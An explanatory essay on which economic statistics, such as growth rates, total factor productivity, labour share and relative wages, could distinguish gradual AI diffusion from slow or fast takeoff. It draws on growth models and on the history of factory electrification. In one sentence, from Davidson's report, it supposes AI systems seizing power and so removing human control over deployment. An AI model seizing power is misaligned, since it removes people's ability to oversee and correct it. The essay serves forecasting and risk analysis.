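# Economic Signs That Would Tell a Slow AI Takeoff from a Fast One

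## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and what counts as an economic sign of them

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers who expect one disagree about how long it will last, with estimates ranging from a month or less to several decades. A takeoff lasting several years would give governments, firms and workers time to notice and respond, while one lasting a few months would give them almost none. Tom Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, adds that a short takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer firms or countries would hold the most capable systems.

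Economic data are an obvious place to look for signs of whether a slow or fast takeoff is coming, because statistical agencies already collect them and AI that transforms the world should eventually raise output. It is much less certain that output would rise early enough to give any warning.

### Doubling times and growth rates

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that much of the later debate uses. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

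Doubling times convert easily into growth rates. If output doubles in n years, average yearly growth is 2^(1/n) − 1.

| World output doubles in | Average growth per year | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3.1% | IMF forecast for 2026 |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Fastest doubling on record, 1962 to 1977 |
| 8 years | 9.1% | Precedes a two-year doubling in a slow takeoff |
| 4 years | 18.9% | Precedes a one-year doubling in a slow takeoff |
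| 1 year | 100% | Christiano's mark for the most intense phase |

The 3.1 percent is the International Monetary Fund's October forecast, down from growth of 3.5 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That figure values each country's output by what it buys locally, which gives extra weight to poorer, faster-growing countries. At market exchange rates, the IMF's April forecast for 2026 was 2.6 percent, according to the Indian brokerage JM Financial Services, and the World Bank put growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*. At growth of 2.6 to 3.1 percent a year, the world economy doubles every 23 to 27 years.

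A "slow" takeoff requires growth about six times today's and four times the fastest sustained rate in Davidson's table of past doublings. An economist who says that AI will raise growth slowly usually means something much smaller, perhaps an extra percentage point a year, arriving over decades. Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for this reason. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared a slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is barely higher than its neighbour.

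That leaves three cases. In *gradual diffusion*, there is no takeoff. AI spreads over decades, as earlier technologies did, and adds at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. In a *slow takeoff*, output accelerates visibly for years and meets Christiano's criterion. In a *fast takeoff*, AI becomes transformative within months or about a year, before output has accelerated much.

Some takeoffs would fall between slow and fast. Suppose world output grew by 4, 10, 20 and 40 percent in successive years and then doubled in the fifth. Output would rise 92 percent over the first four years, just short of doubling, so this takeoff would not be slow by Christiano's criterion. But economists would have had three years of extraordinary growth data before the doubling, so for the purpose of reading economic indicators, it belongs with slow takeoff.

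The criterion also gives little early warning. No one could call a takeoff slow until a four-year doubling had ended, and by then the takeoff would already be obvious. Davidson offers a measure with a more convenient starting point, the time growth takes to rise from 5 percent a year to 20 percent. World growth last averaged more than 5 percent over five years in 1974, so passing that rate would be significant if the growth came from new technology and not from recovery after a war or disaster. He also compares successive doubling times. He calls a takeoff fast if one doubling takes at least four times as long as the next, and slow if it takes no more than twice as long. No doubling completed after 1913 was more than twice as fast as the one before it. Davidson's best guess is that a couple of the doublings during an AI takeoff will be three or four times as fast as the ones before them,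 which puts his expectation between slow and fast.

### What AI can do and what it changes

Economic output measures AI's effects, which can lag behind or run ahead of its capabilities. Davidson therefore separates *capabilities takeoff*, the speed at which AI improves as it approaches and passes human abilities, from *impact takeoff*, the time AI's effect on the world takes to go from significant to transformative. For economic impact, he counts adding about $5 trillion a year to world output as significant, and something like a tenfold rise in the growth rate as transformative.

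His main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The two speeds can differ because firms need not actually make those changes.

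In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his summary of the main findings, Davidson guessed that capabilities would cover this distance in about three years. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, assuming that the systems do what people intend. Use would grow more slowly than capabilities because new technologies normally take decades to affect economic growth noticeably, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block deployment, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to systems they have good reason to trust.

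Davidson held this view only weakly, because effects can catch up all at once. A developer might keep its best systems for its own AI research and start selling them only once they were far more capable. Such systems might also overcome obstacles that stopped weaker ones, for instance by persuading regulators in good faith. And if AI systems seized power, human decisions about deployment would no longer delay the effects.

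How long capabilities takeoff would take is uncertain. Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance that it would take less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten, but warned that these numbers were not robust. They depend on a high estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. With a requirement 100,000 times lower, his chance of a takeoff in under a year rose to about 40 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts of when such AI will arrive have since moved earlier across several methods. Earlier arrival fits the lower requirement better, so short takeoffs probably deserve more weight than Davidson gave them in 2023.

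Sarma and colleagues treat deployment as a separate stage between AI capability and the transformation of society. They cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Framing the same question differently can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69-year gap. I would not read much into either date, but many of these researchers evidently expect capable AI to go unused for a long time. If they are right, a fast takeoff in capabilities could look like gradual diffusion in the output statistics.

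### Output, productivity and where growth comes from

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces, minus the materials, energy and services used up along the way. World output is the sum over all countries. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get better technology, but also when they simply get more equipment, and economists use growth accounting to tell these apart. The handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives the standard identity, which in words is:

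growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

The capital and labour shares are the fractions of income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Nobody observes it directly. Better technology raises it, but so do better management, economies of scale and errors in measuring the other terms.

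If an economy has a capital share of 0.4 and a labour share of 0.6, and each year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, then labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2 percent. Capital contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of output growth and labour 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which leaves 0.8 points for total factor productivity (TFP). If firms then build data centres until capital grows by 6 percent a year, and output growth rises to 3.8 percent, labour productivity growth rises to 2.8 percent. But capital now contributes 2.4 points, so TFP growth is still 0.8 percent. Workers have more capital, but efficiency is improving no faster than before. A jump in labour productivity during an investment boom is therefore weaker evidence of a takeoff than the same jump in TFP.

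Economists who expect gradual diffusion often describe AI as a *general purpose technology*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, define this as a technology that many industries use, that has room to keep improving, and that makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Electricity and computers are the usual examples. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies meet each condition to some degree. They also find that productivity growth was lower in the electrical and computer eras than in the decades just before them.

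However, AI could meet all three conditions in any of the three cases, so we cannot infer the speed of takeoff from the label. Much depends on how strongly AI speeds up research, especially research on AI itself. Electric motors, by comparison, did little to help engineers design better motors.

### What makes an indicator useful

An observation is evidence for one takeoff speed over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the observation's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. If the ratio is one, even a dramatic-looking observation does not help distinguish the two hypotheses.

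Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives gradual diffusion a 60 percent chance and slow and fast takeoff 20 percent each. The chance that US labour productivity grows by more than 4 percent over the coming year is 5 percent under gradual diffusion, 60 percent in the early years of a slow takeoff, and 6 percent in the year before a fast one. The likelihood ratio of slow takeoff to gradual diffusion is therefore 60 / 5 = 12. If productivity does grow that fast, the person updates by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of such growth under that scenario, then rescaling the results to sum to 100 percent.

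| Case | Before | After growth above 4% | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | 60% | 19% | 68% |
| Slow takeoff | 20% | 74% | 10% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 7% | 22% |

A ratio of 12 is large, and few real indicators will come close. Even a strong indicator is useful only if its data arrive in time. During a one-year doubling, output grows by 19 percent in a single quarter, as much as in a whole year of a four-year doubling. Yearly statistics could therefore reveal a slow takeoff near its start, but they would not reveal a fast one until it was over. On forecasting, Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and governments will need several leading indicators they can follow in real time.

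False alarms are the other practical worry. Productivity can jump because firms lay off their least productive workers in a recession, and output can jump after a war. Watching more indicators raises the risk. If ten independent indicators each give a false alarm in 5 percent of years, at least one will do so in about 40 percent of years. Real effects can also cancel each other out. The IMF's October outlook, as ABC News reported it, describes an AI boom offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, so the unremarkable growth forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026 is the net result of two large, opposing effects.

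More specific statistics can help reveal changes that GDP misses. A short forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, notes that GDP did not track the replacement of typists by computers and asks which measure would have. Counts of workers by occupation plausibly would have.

The last column of the table shows the hardest problem. A quiet year halves the probability of a slow takeoff but slightly raises the probability of a fast one, from 20 to 22 percent. A quiet year is almost as likely before a fast takeoff as it is under gradual diffusion, with a likelihood ratio of 95/94. Years of calm statistics could therefore rule out a slow takeoff in those years without showing which of the other two cases was true.

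Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, predicted in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that world GDP would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argues that regulation and slow institutions hold output near its trend, and that AI too weak to get past them changes little. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves nothing if design was never the bottleneck. Christiano replies that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky objects that near-misses often have almost no effect, since chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but build no power stations. Christiano answers that developers select AI for usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzees.

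Christiano's argument seems the better guide to how companies behave, but it does not remove the problem. He still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's summary of the debate. Davidson also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has taken this objection to using GDP further. An indicator that separates gradual diffusion from the run-up to a fast takeoff would have to track something that changes before output does, such as the pace of AI research inside the leading companies or the interest rates that investors demand when they expect sudden growth.

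## What growth models predict at each speed

Growth models turn assumptions about AI into predicted paths for output, wages and other quantities that statistical agencies measure. Most of the recent ones are *task-based models*. Economists who use them disagree mainly about how much the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest of the economy, and how quickly AI will become able to do them.

### How bottlenecks limit the gains

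In a task-based model, output combines a large number of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, driving lorries and caring for patients. Either labour or capital can do each task, and capital includes computers and the AI that runs on them. Firms automate a task once capital can do it more cheaply than people can. If yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, output Y is:

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

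The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output, no matter how abundant the others become.

The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where 1/Y is the average of 1/yᵢ. Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, so that output is 1, and AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/yᵢ falls to zero, so 1/Y falls to 0.5 and output doubles. The workers and machines that did those tasks can then move to the other half. That doubles the amount of each remaining task, so output doubles again, to only four times its starting level.

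When a share s of tasks becomes free, removing the bottleneck multiplies output by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), and moving the freed resources to the other tasks multiplies it by a further 1/(1−s). The combined multiplier is (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)), which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) holds the other tasks fixed, which leaves out the gain from moving resources. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with and without that gain.

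| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ = 0.3, resources stay put | σ = 0.3, resources move | σ = 0.5, resources stay put | σ = 0.5, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

Whether resources move matters about as much as σ does. The smaller multiples are the better guide for the first year or two, when few displaced accountants will have become nurses or electricians, and the larger ones are better over a decade or more.

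The formula does not include how long automation takes. A quadrupling of output is two doublings. If automation produces them over forty years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth, which is gradual diffusion. Over eight years, they are two four-year doublings, the pace of a slow takeoff. Over two years, they are two one-year doublings with no slower doubling before them, which is a fast takeoff. So even severe bottlenecks do not rule out any of the three cases. Which one occurs depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do the tasks and how quickly firms let it do them.

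### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and argue that they will make any acceleration slow. At σ = 0.3, if AI made all software work free, output would rise by less than 1 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of GDP. If AI made all cognitive labour free, output would rise by less than a fifth, because they take cognitive labour to be a third of GDP. Both figures apply only if the amount of other work done stays fixed. If the freed resources could do that work equally well, making cognitive labour free would raise output by nearly 80 percent.

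They have two reasons for choosing such a low σ. First, a large literature estimates how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, mostly at between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still because those estimates include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. That share should have risen if more computing could easily replace other inputs.

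Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, and research in turn makes more automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so it is a better guide to how quickly growth could accelerate than to when it would reach a given level.

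Φ measures the strength of this feedback, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. Φ is 0.95 in the historical case and 2.06 in the computer case. In the simplest equation with this property, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(Φ−1), where Y is output. With Φ near 2, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, for example eight years, then four, two and one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion. In a fast takeoff, each doubling would have to take less than a quarter as long as the one before, which in this equation requires Φ above 3. Smooth feedback through the whole economy therefore tends to produce slow takeoffs, even when growth eventually explodes.

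These simulations rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US business. If the true pace of automation was half that in the tool's results, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

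One modelling result suggests that GDP may be a poor guide to future growth. The historical case compares an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year, and they estimate about an even chance of it this century. Much of their case rests on AI making it possible to manufacture more workers, which people cannot do now. If AI can do workers' jobs, an economy can invest part of its output in more AI workers, which produce more output to invest. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers roughly doubles output even if technology doesn't improve.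 Since some of the extra output pays for research, technology does improve, and output more than doubles.

They also show that growth could explode without any improvement in technology if AI workers are cheap enough. Using 2023 hardware prices and a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computation, they estimate that an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, an economy that saved 20 percent of its income could grow by more than 30 percent a year. At ten times the cost, it would have to save all its income to grow that fast. The brain estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, though hardware has been getting cheaper.

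Their last argument comes from the bottleneck formula. If AI makes 90 percent of tasks free at σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, which would be explosive unless it took many decades. They consider this their weakest argument, because nothing is literally free. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output at most tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that bottlenecks would block very large gains only if σ were below about a third, which they consider lower than the evidence suggests. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold, so the two sides disagree about a measurable number. But even at σ = 0.3, the table shows output rising 27-fold if AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and resources can move. The more important disagreement is about when AI will reach 90 percent. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,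 argues that growth will not accelerate until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In one version of the weak-links paper, the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. In a blog post replying to that version, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and therefore puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040.

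*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature on this question. Its one robust result is that growth rises dramatically and the labour share falls towards zero if machines can replace people in producing goods and services, including more machines. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Scarce land and minerals would slow growth less than people often suppose. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and machines can do everything else, long-run growth is 1/0.05 = 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent.

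A collapsing labour share would be a clear sign of a takeoff, but some models don't predict one. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, growth accelerates while the capital share stays near 37 percent. Automation spreads capital to more tasks, which raises capital's share of income, but better machines also make the automated tasks cheaper, which lowers it. The two effects roughly cancel out, so a steady labour share is only moderate evidence against a takeoff.

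*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds the AI industry itself. Investment buys chips and research, which determine how much computation is available for training and running AI. More computation automates more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Tasks are complements, as in the other models, and expanding too quickly is costly. The model leaves out any effect of AI on TFP, so growth comes entirely from accumulating machines and digital workers. In models of this kind, growth usually levels off once automation is complete. *GATE* also leaves out wages and interest rates, so it can't be checked against some of the most informative data.

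An optional part of *GATE* models investors who do not know how far automation will go. They consider several possible curves linking computation to automated tasks. The curves are identical up to some point, after which all but one flatten out. Investors cannot rule out a curve until AI reaches the point where it flattens, so they hold back even if full automation is coming. Capital expenditure may therefore understate what AI is about to do.

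### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that is easier to compare with current data because it gives values for familiar US statistics up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September. The three scenarios are not forecasts, and the economists assign no probabilities to them.

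They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers, and all other occupations. AI affects only cognitive tasks. They set σ at 0.5, and without AI the economy grows by 2 percent a year. The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
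| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupations. The extreme scenario's reach of 50 percent is near the top of a set of feasibility ratings published in 2024. AI has improved a great deal since then, so 50 percent is not necessarily an upper limit.

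To a first approximation, AI raises TFP by the labour share times the share of tasks AI can affect, times the share of that work done with it, times the gain (measured as a logarithm). In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, because automation also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. The full results for the start of 2030 are:

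| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth, % a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labour share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Return to capital after depreciation, % a year | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
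| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

The modest scenario is gradual diffusion, while the extreme one looks like the early part of a slow takeoff. Korinek and colleagues report growth as a change in logarithms, and on that scale output must grow 17.3 percent a year to double in four years. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent, enough to double output in four and a half years, but only at the end. GDP in 2030 is just 40 percent above its mid-2026 level, well short of a doubling. The model also covers only the United States, while Christiano's criterion applies to the whole world.

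The substantial scenario could be a slow or a fast takeoff, because the economy might settle at 5.4 percent growth or keep accelerating. That rate would beat the best year of the dot-com boom, 4.7 percent in 1999. The same economists surveyed 10,980 US adults in August about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they fed the answers into the model, the median respondent's implied growth for 2030 was 5.3 percent, close to the rate in the substantial scenario.

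### Which numbers would separate first

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. All three start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of tasks and firms used it for 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The first two percentages then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, and their product, AI's share of all work, rises even more slowly. Under the model's formulas, AI would do about 7 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario and 2 percent in the modest one. By the start of 2030, those shares would be 30 and 4 percent.

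The economists say that AI's muted effect on the job market so far fits a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one equally well, and that they can't yet rule out any of the three scenarios. They think the next year or two may make things clearer.

By 2030, GDP growth and total factor productivity growth differ most between the scenarios, and in the extreme scenario both are more than seven times what they would be without AI. Unemployment among cognitive workers is six times its normal level in the extreme scenario. Unemployment would be much less useful for recognising the substantial scenario, because a mild recession could easily cause the same rise in the overall rate, from 3.8 to 4.6 percent. The labour share is a better sign of that scenario, since it falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

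Relative wages may be more useful than the average wage. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations end up 34 percent higher. The average rises by 9.7 percent, which doesn't show either change. An ordinary recession seems unlikely to open a gap that large between office workers and everyone else.

Some of these results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. The *elasticity of capital supply* is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. The baseline value is 3. At a value of 1, new data centres and machines arrive slowly, so their owners earn more and workers earn less. In the extreme scenario, the return to capital then reaches 10.3 percent, and average wages fall 9.2 percent below the path without AI. If capital is available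 without limit at today's price, average wages end up 30 percent above that path, and the return stays at 6.5 percent, the same as without AI. Someone watching only the return to capital would then miss the transformation. The labour share is a steadier guide because it falls to between 41 and 49 percent across the whole range of elasticities.

The return to capital might also rise further than the table shows. The model does not link the return to households' saving decisions, and the economists say that adding this link could raise it substantially.

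Wage rigidity determines whether AI hurts cognitive workers through lower pay or lost jobs. In the baseline, half of the gap between actual cognitive wages and the wages that would keep everyone employed closes each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below its path without AI, while unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6 percent. If a tenth of the gap closes each year, pay ends up 2.8 percent above that path and unemployment reaches 24 percent. Neither wages nor unemployment is a reliable sign alone, but the total cognitive wage bill (pay times employment) falls by roughly 27 to 43 percent in every version.

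### Why the model cannot show a fast takeoff

This model takes smooth paths for AI capabilities as inputs, so faster research does not lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues include research only as a roughly fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 5 percent and TFP growth rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The economists call these effects a likely lower bound and add that the model cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek obtain when automated research speeds up further research.

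A fast takeoff depends on this loop, in which AI improves AI research and the research produces better AI. Someone could use the model to work out what would follow a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but not to predict whether one is coming. The loop might also be weak. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the bottleneck argument to research and finds that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20 percent of a laboratory's budget, making them 10 percent better speeds up its research by about 2 percent. That share can grow as AI takes over more of the work, so the limit may not last.

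Bottlenecks could also explain why, as Davidson warns, dangerous abilities may arrive well before economic signs of them. Charles Jones points out that breaking one link can disable a whole chain, so the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its risks arrive sooner. By Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic, AI that made all software work free would raise GDP too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Yet someone malicious might be able to use the same AI to break into the financial system.

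## Electrification and why its gains took decades

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories probably started running machinery on it the following year. Manufacturing productivity did not take off until the 1920s. Economists who expect AI to spread gradually often cite this gap of about forty years, a comparison that comes largely from the economic historian Paul David. His *Computer and Dynamo* argued that the information revolution also needs a long time frame. A shorter version appeared in 1990 as *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David also stressed that such transitions depend on historical accidents, so we can't simply apply the forty years to AI. We have to ask what caused the delay and whether AI faces the same obstacles.

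### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

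The earliest electrified factories kept all of this and replaced only the steam engine. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called *group drive*. A few put a motor on every machine and used no shafts. This method, *unit drive*, became the most common only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

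The table shows Devine's figures for electric motors and output per hour alongside TFP estimates from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Each growth rate is a yearly average over the preceding decade, except that the first two TFP figures are both the average for 1889 to 1909.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Growth of output per hour | TFP growth |
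|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

By 1919, electric motors drove more than half of factory machinery, yet productivity growth had slowed. Within ten years, it had sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. An economist who compared electrification with productivity growth in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electricity did little for productivity.

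The economist needed data on how factories used their motors, but Devine notes that nobody ever collected comprehensive figures. The nearest substitute is power capacity per unit of capital, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. Power capacity per unit of capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919, then rose by 36 percent in a decade. It rose at the same time as productivity, so it would have helped to explain the surge but not to predict it.

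The surge was also much smaller outside the factories. David and Wright put TFP growth for the whole private economy at about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year. So electrification was gradual diffusion even at its peak, and it produced far less growth than a slow takeoff requires.

### Why factories waited

Manufacturers learned early what unit drive could do. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from factories that had raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But these gains usually required reorganising the factory. Switching to electricity without reorganising saved less than 1 percent of production costs, because group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent and fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of those costs.

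When a firm has already paid for a working steam-driven factory, replacing it makes sense only if the full cost of producing in a new factory, including the cost of building it, is lower than the running cost of the old one. David and Wright consider this the main reason factories were slow to adopt electric power before the 1920s, when good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants. Some old plants lasted much longer. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

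This obstacle should be much weaker for AI that arrives as software, because the customer keeps its offices and most of its computers while the supplier pays for the data centres. Old software remains an obstacle, since it may be cheap to keep running but hard for an AI system to read or operate. New factories could adopt unit drive easily because they had nothing to scrap, so comparing new and established firms would show how much old systems matter for AI. If established firms now gain as much from AI as start-ups in the same industry, and about as soon, old capital is no longer holding them back. If start-ups stay well ahead, much of the gain will come only after they displace their older competitors.

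Electrification was slow partly because power was expensive for large factories. By 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a small workshop, but large factories could still drive their machines more cheaply with steam. Cheap electricity required steam turbines, long-distance transmission and political changes that freed utilities from town governments and let them build regional networks. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57 percent of it. David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of purchased power fell substantially in real terms.

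Most companies have bought AI from large central suppliers from the start, over networks that already reached them. Price could still hold them back, but what matters is the price of a finished piece of work, including the time people spend checking it. Cheaper computation makes little difference if checking is most of the cost. The best evidence would be how customers respond to cuts in that price. If use rises sharply whenever the price falls, price is still a constraint, but if a large cut barely changes use, something else is limiting adoption.

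Unit drive required machine tools that could take a motor, which manufacturers did not generally build in 1901. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Speed control was also a problem because alternating-current motors, though cheap and simple, ran at a fixed speed. This mattered less once factories bought specialised machines that each did one job.

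AI faces a version of this problem. An employee who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies the answer into an otherwise unchanged process is using AI much as the early mills used motors. An AI agent that carries out the whole task is closer to unit drive, but it needs software it can operate and permission to act. This stage should be shorter for AI because firms can rewrite software in months, whereas a good lathe lasts for decades. The relevant measure is the share of AI-assisted work that is done from start to finish without passing through a person. Counting the firms that use AI would not capture this, just as counting motors in 1919 would not have shown how factories used them. Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios differ partly in their assumptions about a similar quantity.

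Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. This worked best in a single-storey factory, which was also cheaper to build because its walls and roof no longer had to support heavy shafts. Overhead cranes could now reach every part of the floor. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by 52 percent between 1919 and 1929.

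The office equivalent of a factory's layout is the order in which work passes between departments and waits for approval. A company can change that order without building anything, so the delay should be shorter for office work, though warehouses, hospitals and building sites may still need new equipment or premises before AI changes much. One sign of reorganisation would be a large fall in the total time routine work takes, such as the days between an insurance claim and its payment. If AI shortens each step but the claim still takes three weeks, the firm has added AI without reorganising, as factories did when they used an electric motor to turn an existing line shaft.

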